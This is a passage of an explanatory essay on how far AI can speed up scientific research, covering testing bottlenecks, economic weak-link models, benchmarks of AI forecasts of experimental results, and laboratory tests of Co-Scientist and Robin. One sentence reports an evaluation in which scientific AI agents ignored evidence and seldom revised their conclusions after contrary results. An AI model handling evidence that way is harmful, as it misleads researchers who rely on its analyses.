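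The extra proposals do make a good ranking more valuable. A set of 25 proposals contains only two or three good ideas, so even a perfect ranking could raise the number of successes only from 2 to 2.5. With 100 proposals, a perfect ranking could raise the number to 10.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that without large investments in testing, automated idea generation will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench." They recommend testing ideas first by computer, then in small studies, and at full scale only if they pass the earlier tests. They also want AI agents to estimate an experiment's cost before proposing it.

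*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a hypothetical search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The programme can afford to make six, and the instrument schedule has room to measure two. With ten times as many proposals, the programme could still measure only two, though simulations might pick better candidates.

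DeBardeleben argues that making reasoning easy does not make choosing and checking easy, because reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made, and only an institution can take responsibility for acting on a result. This argument is stronger for checking than for choosing. Picking two compositions out of 10,000 is mostly reasoning from existing evidence, and an AI that did it well would reduce the number of measurements needed.

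Letting one ranking fill every slot is risky. DeBardeleben points out that each project in a programme can look plausible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption, and suggests reserving some capacity for experiments that could expose it. A reader who commented on Blekhman's essay suggested that any laboratory could check its ranking by testing two or three low-ranked ideas alongside the top ones and comparing the hit rates over several rounds. If the low-ranked ideas do just as well, the ranking isn't helping.

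### The economists' version

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends this reasoning from time to money. He treats research as a large set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and lets a laboratory spread a fixed budget across them as it likes. The rate of progress depends on

[average over all tasks of r^θ]^(1/θ),

where r is the output of each task and θ measures how badly a weak task holds back the rest. At θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, so brilliance at one task makes up for failure at another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the average that Amdahl's law uses. If two equally important tasks each start at 1 and one becomes infinitely good, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Earlier work by Jones and Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1. That study looked at differences among people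 working together, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

Jones starts from figures showing that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, then asks what would happen if AI became infinitely good at some tasks. The third column below gives the results from plain Amdahl's law, and the last gives his results, in which the laboratory moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks.

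| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of spending freed | Speed-up if the money doesn't move | Speed-up if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 14/15 | 15 | 225 |

Each figure in the last column is the square of the one beside it because automated tasks stop taking time and the remaining tasks get a bigger budget. The last column therefore assumes that spending twice as much on a task doubles its output. That is reasonable for recruiting patients, since more money can bring in more hospitals, but more money can't shorten 96 weeks of treatment. The third column is probably more accurate for clinical trials.

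The table shows why Jones thinks the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers do now, however capable it is. In his own field, he notes, a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He makes a similar point about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, which solved an important part of drug design without speeding up the whole process much.

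Other economists apply the idea to entire economies and call the limiting tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) writes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors in a desktop computer as they had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to do things like decide which hypothesis to test. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which every task is essential and total output can't exceed that of the scarcest one. In their simulations, if AI continues past patterns of automation, annual economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, compared with roughly 2% historically. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

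Jones and Tonetti base these projections on history. They calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the US private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth through 2023. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when each task was automated, a step they call heroic, and they describe their numbers as preliminary. Critics question the pace of automation more than the logic. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor thinks automation will arrive sooner and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

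Research also yields less per scientist than it used to. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Charles Jones (2025) suggests that AI could supply the extra effort. If so, part of any speed-up would only offset the decline. Benjamin Jones therefore expects a burst of AI progress to help more at first than in the long run.

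### How much faster could science go?

One of the most ambitious forecasts is in Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He counts those years from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can direct experiments remotely.

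Amodei accepts much of what Blekhman says about limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, experiments often have to follow one another, and a project such as curing cancer may take a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can reduce. But he expects AI to eventually find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing some animal studies with laboratory methods. He also argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that more talent could make them ten times as frequent. One example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system it comes from since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see its use. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

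His evidence is suggestive at best. He notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries and takes this as a sign of skill, but it could also reflect better laboratories and more money. CRISPR's delay looks avoidable in hindsight, when it is easy to overlook the other bacterial curiosities that led to nothing useful.

Exenatide's three trials took about four of the nearly seventeen years between the rat paper and the final result. Removing every other delay, including each wait for money, drugs and patients, would have made the work about four times faster, so a tenfold speed-up would also have required shorter or fewer trials. A whole field can speed up more than any one project if it has enough patients and laboratories to run more projects at once. Amodei's forecast would gain support if techniques as important as CRISPR started to arrive several times a year, or if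 drugs began to need fewer rounds of trials.

Google DeepMind staff wrote in July 2026 that AI agents had made ideas abundant, but that the gap between proposing ideas and validating them was widening in most disciplines. Automated laboratories suit only some fields, and they can't make cells grow faster. The company builds AI agents for science, so acknowledging this gap goes against its interest, though it also wants governments to invest more in AI and in facilities to test AI's ideas. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise expects places with unusual instruments and data to matter more.

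Tomašev and colleagues add that AI could make some trials slower. As treatments become more personalised, each suits fewer patients, and recruiting enough of them takes longer. Existing medical records can't replace trials because they show correlations without establishing causes. But testing costs can change greatly. Genome sequencing has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude, while drug development has become far more expensive. Longer queues for instruments, and more conclusive results only where capacity grows, would support the view that testing sets the pace. Evidence against it would be many more successes from laboratories that have better AI rankings of what to test but the same capacity.

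Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that slow trials limit what AI can do for medicine, but they don't think the discussion should end there. They ask whether regulators and researchers could make trials faster, for instance by testing more on computers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Their evidence includes research papers written by leading AI agents, which expert reviewers firmly rejected.

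Kapoor and colleagues' view is easier to test than a forecast for all of science, because countries and funders change their rules at different times. If two health systems have the same AI tools and only one speeds up its approvals, Kapoor and colleagues should expect that system to find out sooner whether new ideas work. If both systems got results faster by the same amount, better AI would be the likelier explanation.

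## Can AI foresee the result without the experiment?

If testing sets the pace of research, a laboratory could save a lot of time by knowing which tests to skip. Forecasting an experiment's result requires no patients, animals or instruments. *MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) estimates that language models can judge 1,000 scientific claims for $1 to $173, depending on the model and how much searching or programming it does first. At about 17 cents per idea or less, a laboratory could screen every idea it has. Whether it should do so depends on how often the forecasts are right and whether anyone can tell which ones to trust.

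### Keeping the answers out of reach

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If a paper came out before then, the model may recall the result rather than predict it. Researchers therefore test forecasts on results published after the cutoff, and either switch off web search or restrict it to older documents.

When Jansen and colleagues let two models search only papers older than the claim being judged, each model got 71% of claims right. Without the date limit, the scores rose to 87% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 90% for OpenAI's o4-mini, because the searches could turn up the answer.

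A training cutoff is not fully reliable either. Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) point out in *Experiments or Outcomes?* that findings may circulate earlier as preprints or abstracts, and that AI companies don't fully disclose what they train on. The safest method is to forecast the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, and then run them.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) built *SciPredict*, which they describe as the first benchmark for predicting experimental outcomes in the natural sciences. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI. Experts picked papers that appeared after 31 March 2025 and turned them into 405 questions, half from biology and a quarter each from physics and chemistry. The forecaster sees how the researchers set up the experiment and what they measured, then predicts what they found.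 Building the benchmark took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000.

In one question, researchers gave food puzzles to two species of capuchin monkey and measured how well the monkeys tolerated one another while eating. The forecaster chooses among four outcomes, and the correct answer is that white-faced capuchins came lowest in both tolerance and problem-solving. Other questions require a number within a set range or a written answer that meets every criterion on a list. A question about fear learning in mice has seven criteria.

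The team tested 15 models without web search, and the models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right. Experts, most of them with doctorates, answered questions close to their own specialities and got 82 of the 405 right, or 20%. The models were OpenAI's o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro; Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B; Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 235B; and DeepSeek v3.

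| Forecaster | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | All | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 24% | 26% | 25% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 25% | 26% | 23% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19% | 21% | 22% | 21% | 3.6 |
| Human experts | 9% | 23% | 26% | 20% | 3.0 |

A score of 25% can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, because many of the questions have a huge number of possible answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 13% of the numerical questions right and 22% of the written ones (38% with partial credit). It scored 36% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25% to 33% with three or four options. That is only slightly better than chance, on the format that most resembles a real screening decision. The experts' 20% probably understates how well scientists can predict the results of their own planned experiments, since these experts saw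 only a short description of somebody else's.

Sehwag and colleagues also had each forecaster rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they chose 1 and about 80% of the time when they chose 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whichever rating they gave. The models' confidence ratings were no better as a guide to accuracy. Qwen 3 235B rated its confidence at 4.7 out of 5 on average and got 17% of the questions right.

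The experts had only 82 correct answers in total, so they can't have given their top rating to more than about 100 of the 405 questions. Even specialists couldn't foresee the results of most of the experiments, though they usually recognized this.

Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Most models did worse when they first wrote their own notes, often because those notes included irrelevant details or misleading assumptions.

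Much stronger models have come out since this test, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. It is hard to guess how much better newer models would do, because SciPredict scores have a correlation of only about 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Some models with strong exam results, including GPT-5.2, did worse on SciPredict than those results would suggest.

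### Machine-learning experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gave more recent models a different forecasting test. It used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction software, and started from a middling solution to each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 proposed changes to the code, such as adding a variable or combining two methods. The researchers told the models to make half the changes helpful and half harmful but plausible enough for a competent researcher to suggest in good faith.

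Each model wrote the code for its own ideas and ran it. That produced 288 ideas with measured results, of which 269 were usable. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change.

| Model | R² | Right about the direction | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
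| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² measures how closely the predicted changes follow the real ones, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect straight line. Its square root is the correlation between the two, which is √0.49 = 0.7 for Opus 5.5.

The last column follows from that correlation if forecasts and results both follow a bell curve. Suppose Opus 5.5 ranks 100 ideas. The highest of 100 values typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked idea's forecast and the best idea's actual result should each be about that far above average. With a correlation of 0.7, an idea's result is on average 0.7 times as far above the mean as its forecast, so the top-ranked idea's result should be about 1.75 standard deviations above average. Choosing that idea therefore captures about 70% of the best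 idea's advantage over the average idea, while a random pick would on average capture none. The 70% share is the same for ten ideas or a thousand.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, this correlation is the predictive validity, with the forecast as the screen. It varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on spotting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. A laboratory that trusted a model because it forecast well on one problem could be badly wrong on the next.

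The models could also both be wrong about the same change. GPT-6 Astra proposed a change to the dog-breed software that it expected to make the results worse, and Opus 5.5 forecast a large drop in the score, but the score rose by one standard deviation.

Some features of the study probably make the forecasters look better than they are. Real research agents try to propose only good ideas, while this set contained many intended to fail, which makes good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. Someone who knew only whether each idea was intended to succeed or fail would have predicted the direction of the result correctly roughly 74% of the time, judging by how often the ideas moved the score as intended, compared with 82% for Opus 5.5. The competitions are also old and public, so the models may have read which tricks worked on them.

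Other features of the test may have lowered the forecasters' scores. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the error may come from noise in the results. Many changes also had almost no effect, so whether they appeared to help or hurt could depend on how the data happened to be split. Longer reasoning helped the three strongest models, raising Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest. The models didn't favour their own ideas when forecasting, which matters if the same model is to propose ideas and choose among them.

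The study tested runs limited to 15 minutes, where a laboratory loses little by running every experiment. Forecasts would be far more useful for training a large language model, which can take months, but the study does not show how accurate they would be there.

### Judging whether a claim is feasible

Screening an idea often means judging whether it is plausible enough to pursue, without predicting a measurement. Jansen and colleagues built a benchmark of 8,400 claims by having a language model write pairs of claims, one true and one infeasible, from each of 500 papers on superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A materials scientist who checked 100 of the claims against the source papers agreed with the labels 93% of the time at first and 99% after a second look.

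Among systems without the source papers, the best was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with 20 worked examples in its instructions. It scored 72%, where guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same kind of examples and a search of older papers, scored 71%. The two would screen ideas very differently, because Claude accepted most claims and o4-mini rejected most. The table applies their error rates to 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would work.

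| Screen | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Hit rate among ideas that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87 | 396 | 18% |
| o4-mini with search | 60 | 162 | 27% |

Claude would suit a laboratory that has cheap tests and wants to miss as few good ideas as possible. A laboratory with expensive tests might prefer o4-mini, although it would miss 40 of the 100 good ideas. If only 1% of ideas worked, 2% of those that passed Claude's screening and 3% of those that passed o4-mini's would be good.

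These figures assume that real ideas are as easy to judge as the benchmark's claims, but real ideas may be easier or harder. A language model wrote the false claims, and a claim invented to be infeasible may differ from a failed idea that a chemist had believed in. Papers rarely report failures, so the benchmark's makers had few real ones to use.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested newer models on 615 claims from the same benchmark and varied the information given with each claim. With only the claim, five models scored between 60% (GPT-4o) and 68% (GPT-5.1). When the researchers added descriptions of the relevant experiments but not their results, four of the five did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67% to 53%, and with only half of the descriptions it fell to 48%, slightly below chance. The researchers suggest that models treat an experiment on the same topic as support for a claim, even when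 it doesn't test the claim. That is a serious flaw for screening research proposals, which usually contain a hypothesis and a plan for experiments but no results.

The models scored 64% to 66% when they were also given the reported results, no better than GPT-5.1 had scored with the claim alone. In the original study, o4-mini scored 96% with the full source paper, so the summaries probably omitted details that the claims depended on.

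### SciFy and FARSCAPE

Ferraro, one of the three researchers behind that experiment, is also on a team in *SciFy*, a 32-month programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The programme began as a way to check rivals' claims about new technology, such as a quantum computer that can break codes. The teams build software that splits a claim into parts, checks each part against scientific principles, data or simulations, and judges whether the whole claim is feasible. They work through three timed trials, on materials, AI and quantum computing.

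FARSCAPE, from the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), is one of these systems. According to GTRI's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026), up to 16 agents work on separate parts of a claim at once. One might search papers while another tests the claim against known physics. A main agent compares their findings, rechecks the evidence and rates the claim from "highly feasible" to "highly infeasible", giving its reasons and any questions it couldn't resolve. A human analyst can challenge or redirect the agents. The system can also repeat the analysis daily, weekly or monthly as new papers appear.

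In the materials trial, the teams had 48 hours to assess more than 200 PhD-level problems. One claim was that adding fluorine compounds to the liquid in a lithium-ion battery would let it run at up to 10 volts. All the teams reached "moderate" agreement with human experts, which was DARPA's goal, according to Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims*. GTRI describes itself as a top performer but gives no accuracy figure.

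Matching expert judgment is a weaker standard for an AI than predicting results correctly. Experts in SciPredict mispredicted four outcomes in five, so a system that copied them perfectly would have been wrong just as often. Clayton Kerce, who leads FARSCAPE, recalled that experts changed their own assessment 19% of the time after seeing the AI's analysis. The analysis may have corrected them or persuaded them of a mistake, and only experiments could show which.

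DARPA has asked GTRI to help adapt the method into a tool for screening research proposals sent to the agency. The tool would flag technical risks and earlier work for a human programme manager. This is a more modest task than predicting results, and the manager can check each point the tool flags.

### Experiments on people

Forecasts have done best on experiments that measure how people respond to text. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer many times as participants with different backgrounds, then predicted each effect by comparing the simulated answers between groups. *AI Forecasting*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85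 between predicted and actual effects, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high on unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read.

That correlation is higher than Opus 5.5's on machine learning, even though it comes from a much older model. Language models learn from what people write, so it makes sense that they imitate survey answers better than they predict what a new catalyst will do. But the correlation pools effects from many different surveys. Choosing among five similar versions of one message is harder, because the differences between them are smaller. GPT-4 also exaggerated the size of the effects, according to Bansal and colleagues, while the models in their own study underestimated them. When the real improvement was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 forecast about 1.2 and Kimi K3 about 0.5.

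Results are weaker outside surveys. According to *The AI interviewer*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which test interventions in real settings, and the predictions were right about 78% of the time. The review *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that such forecasts have blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms matter. In a replication of 154 psychology experiments, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where a treatment's effect depends on a second factor. Researchers need to predict interactions to know which patients or voters will respond to a treatment.

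Training AI on past experiments can improve its predictions of new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on 2.9 million responses from 210 studies. On studies it had never seen, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before the training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's did. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) registered their predictions before having people play 1,500 new strategic games. AI agents built from data on a few related games predicted the players' first moves better, on average, than standard game theory did.

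In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to groups that discuss a foreign-policy decision. Simulated participants matched the human result in all three experiments on individuals, and the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons between groups. The researchers suggest using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on real groups. However, the human study dates from 2022, and they used GPT-4o, whose training data run to October 2023 and may include the results. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, cautions that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding them.

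### What such forecasts are worth

Moderately accurate forecasts are often good enough for ranking ideas. If a laboratory has 100 ideas and money for 20 tests, a forecast that costs a few cents only has to improve on the way the laboratory chooses now. Opus 5.5's correlation of 0.7 would be valuable in a field with slow tests, if it held up there. The results so far support using forecasts this way for machine learning and survey experiments. The case is much weaker for chemistry and biology, because the best model did only slightly better than guessing on SciPredict's multiple-choice questions.

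A laboratory saves more time if it can trust some forecasts enough to skip those experiments. For that, calibration matters more than average accuracy. Suppose a laboratory has 100 planned experiments and wants to skip 20. Its experts, like those in SciPredict, are right about only 20 of the 100 results, but they can pick out 20 experiments where they are right 80% of the time. If the laboratory skips those, it draws four wrong conclusions. Now suppose it uses a model that is right about 25 of the 100 results, but is no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If the laboratory skips any 20 experiments based on the model's forecasts, it should expect 15 wrong conclusions.

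Poor calibration is sometimes easy to fix. Models that consistently predict changes about half as large as the real ones still rank ideas well, and a laboratory can scale up their forecasts. The models in SciPredict had a worse problem. Their accuracy was the same at every level of confidence, so rescaling their confidence ratings could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

One partial remedy is for an expert to decide which results are foreseeable and leave forecasting them to a model. Sehwag and colleagues found that the models, too, were more accurate on questions that experts had rated as predictable. Having an expert do this takes some time for every idea, so it could work for a few dozen proposed experiments but not for a million molecules.

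The other remedy is to compare the model's forecasts with the results. If a model gives 20 ideas an 80% chance of working and only ten work, the laboratory learns to distrust its 80% forecasts. A machine-learning team can collect 20 results in an afternoon, but a group that runs clinical trials may wait decades for as many. The fields that would gain most from skipping tests are therefore also the slowest to find out whether they can trust the forecasts.

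## Laboratory tests of ideas proposed by AI

The most direct way to judge an AI system's ideas is to test some of them. Biologists have done this with two systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse built. *Nature* published papers on both on 19 May 2026. Each system consists of several language-model agents with different jobs. Both help researchers decide what to test, and Robin also analyses the results. People carried out the laboratory work in the tests so far.

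### How Co-Scientist produces and ranks hypotheses

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and can add ideas or comment on what comes back. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes what the agents, all based on Google's Gemini model, then do:

1. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into tasks and gives them to the other agents, which can work at the same time.
2. A generation agent searches papers and databases and proposes hypotheses.
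3. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the list doesn't fill up with versions of one idea.
4. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a journal's reviewer would.
5. A ranking agent runs a tournament. It compares hypotheses two at a time, sometimes through a simulated debate, and adjusts their ratings after each match.
6. An evolution agent combines and refines the highest-rated hypotheses, which compete again.
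7. A meta-review agent looks for patterns in the debates and writes the final proposal. It also tells the generation and reflection agents about common faults, so that they avoid repeating them.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In chess, a player rated A beats a player rated B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a player with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unlikely.

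Co-Scientist rates hypotheses much as chess players are rated, but a language model decides who wins each match, so a high rating means that the model prefers a hypothesis to its rivals, not that the hypothesis is true. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) acknowledge in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* that the ratings have no independent ground truth. To check them, Google's team had the system answer hard science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. Experts also preferred Co-Scientist's proposals to those of other models, and their preferences broadly agreed with the ratings, but this comparison covered only 11 open research goals and measured opinion.

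### Leukaemia drugs

Google's researchers asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Human experts chose five of its 30 highest-ranked proposals for laboratory tests, and three of those drugs killed leukaemia cells, according to *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*. Gottweis and Natarajan report that drugs the system suggested worked in several lines of leukaemia cells, at concentrations relevant to treatment.

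Five drugs are too few to measure a hit rate precisely. Three successes out of five, or 60%, are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. A bigger problem is that many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish. If 30% of the drugs that an expert would find plausible have this effect, five of them chosen at random would produce three or more successes about one time in six.

The experts rejected 25 of the 30 proposals, so the hit rate depends on both the system's proposals and the experts' choices. Testing five drugs that the same experts had picked without Co-Scientist would have provided a useful comparison.

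### Liver fibrosis

A test at Stanford University did include a human competitor. The geneticist Gary Peltz and his team asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes contribute to liver fibrosis, which is scarring that follows long-term injury, such as from a viral infection or heavy drinking. Doctors have few treatments for it. Epigenomic changes are chemical changes to DNA and the proteins around it that turn genes up or down without altering the DNA sequence. Peltz told PsyPost that the team used a single prompt (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*).

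Co-Scientist suggested drugs against three kinds of protein that make or read these changes. Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two other proteins to target. There was good evidence for targeting one of them, EZH2, because drugs that block it had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment.

Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. The team grew human stem cells into organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue, and engineered them so that cells making collagen, the main material of scars, glowed. It then added one of the drugs together with TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring. A brighter glow meant more scarring. The team also counted cells to see whether a drug was toxic. For comparison, some organoids received neither TGFβ nor a drug, some received only TGFβ, and some received TGFβ with one of three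 drugs that had prevented scarring in earlier work.

| Target | Who chose it | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked scarring |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | All three blocked scarring |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No benefit, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No benefit |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No benefit |

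Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. With only five targets, that could easily be luck. If Co-Scientist and Peltz were equally good at choosing targets, and two of the five worked, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The comparison also includes only one scientist, who ran the experiment and chose his targets partly based on how often they appeared in the fibrosis literature.

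Guan and colleagues note that vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, had already made scar-forming cells less active in the laboratory and reduced fibrosis in rodents, though few papers had connected the drug to liver fibrosis. Co-Scientist's contribution was to pick out this neglected lead, which is useful to a scientist who can't read everything.

The organoids are a screening test, and it is uncertain how well they predict a drug's effect in patients. They contain no immune cells, which play a large part in liver disease. The team added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment showed that vorinostat can prevent scarring but did not test whether it can reverse the scars most patients already have. The EZH2 drugs had worked in mice but failed in the organoids, and only tests in people could show which result better predicts the effect in patients.

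The laboratory step took about four weeks for each batch. The cells needed ten days of preparation and three more in small wells before the team added the drugs. The team measured scarring from day 17 to day 25, or to day 31 for some drugs, and repeated the experiment over several batches. Co-Scientist could replace Peltz's literature search, but the organoids would not have grown any faster. Its suggestions could still save about a month each time they kept the team from testing a batch of drugs that didn't work.

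### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin covers more of the cycle because it also analyses the data. FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* describes how it combines Crow and Falcon, which search and summarise papers, with Finch, which analyses experimental data. All three are earlier agents. For a given disease, Robin suggests a process in the body to target, an experiment to measure it and drugs to try. People run the experiment and return the data. Robin analyses the data in several independent runs, combines the results into one conclusion and uses it to propose what to do next.

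FutureHouse tested ideas from its AI system, Robin, on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. A layer of cells behind the retina swallows the worn-out parts of light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed looking for drugs that make this layer swallow more. Ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, another eye disease, had this effect. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists KL001 as a second drug that worked. Robin then proposed measuring which genes ripasudil switched on. Its analysis pointed to ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, as a possible explanation and a possible new target. The team also confirmed findings in cells from human donors (Ghareeb, *Robin*, 2026).

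The follow-up experiment is the main advance over Co-Scientist, because a project usually needs several rounds of experiments and each has to start from the result of the last. But the experiments ran at their usual speed, so the time saved per round depends on how long people would have spent on the analysis.

Automating the analysis also adds the risk that an agent will mishandle evidence. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised their conclusions after contrary results in only 26% of cases. Robin's repeated analyses should average out random errors, but they can't remove an error that occurs in every run.

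Like exenatide, ripasudil has the advantage that doctors already know how people tolerate it, at least as a glaucoma treatment. It makes cells in a dish swallow more debris, but researchers still have to show that this helps patients keep more of their sight. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both systems had fairly simple hypotheses to test, of the form "this drug will work for that disease". It is clear what experiment would test such a hypothesis. An explanation of how something in nature works is harder to find and to check, and Co-Scientist's best-known result is one such explanation.

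### A ten-year question answered in two days

The bacteriologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study how antibiotic resistance spreads. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, sometimes carry genes from one bacterium to another. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each phage can infect only a narrow range of bacteria, but the team had found a family of mobile genetic elements, called cf-PICIs, in many different species and wanted to know how they got there.

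The team's experiments had shown that the elements make their own shells and attach tails taken from different phages, including phages that infect unrelated species. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) later published the evidence in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*.

*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Google's AI Co-Scientist. Checking a fresh AI hypothesis can take decades, so the team asked a question whose answer they already had and had kept secret while a patent was pending. Co-Scientist replied within two days, according to a BBC report quoted on Slashdot, and its top hypothesis matched the team's finding that the genetic elements they studied take tails from different phages. Penadés was so surprised that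 he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

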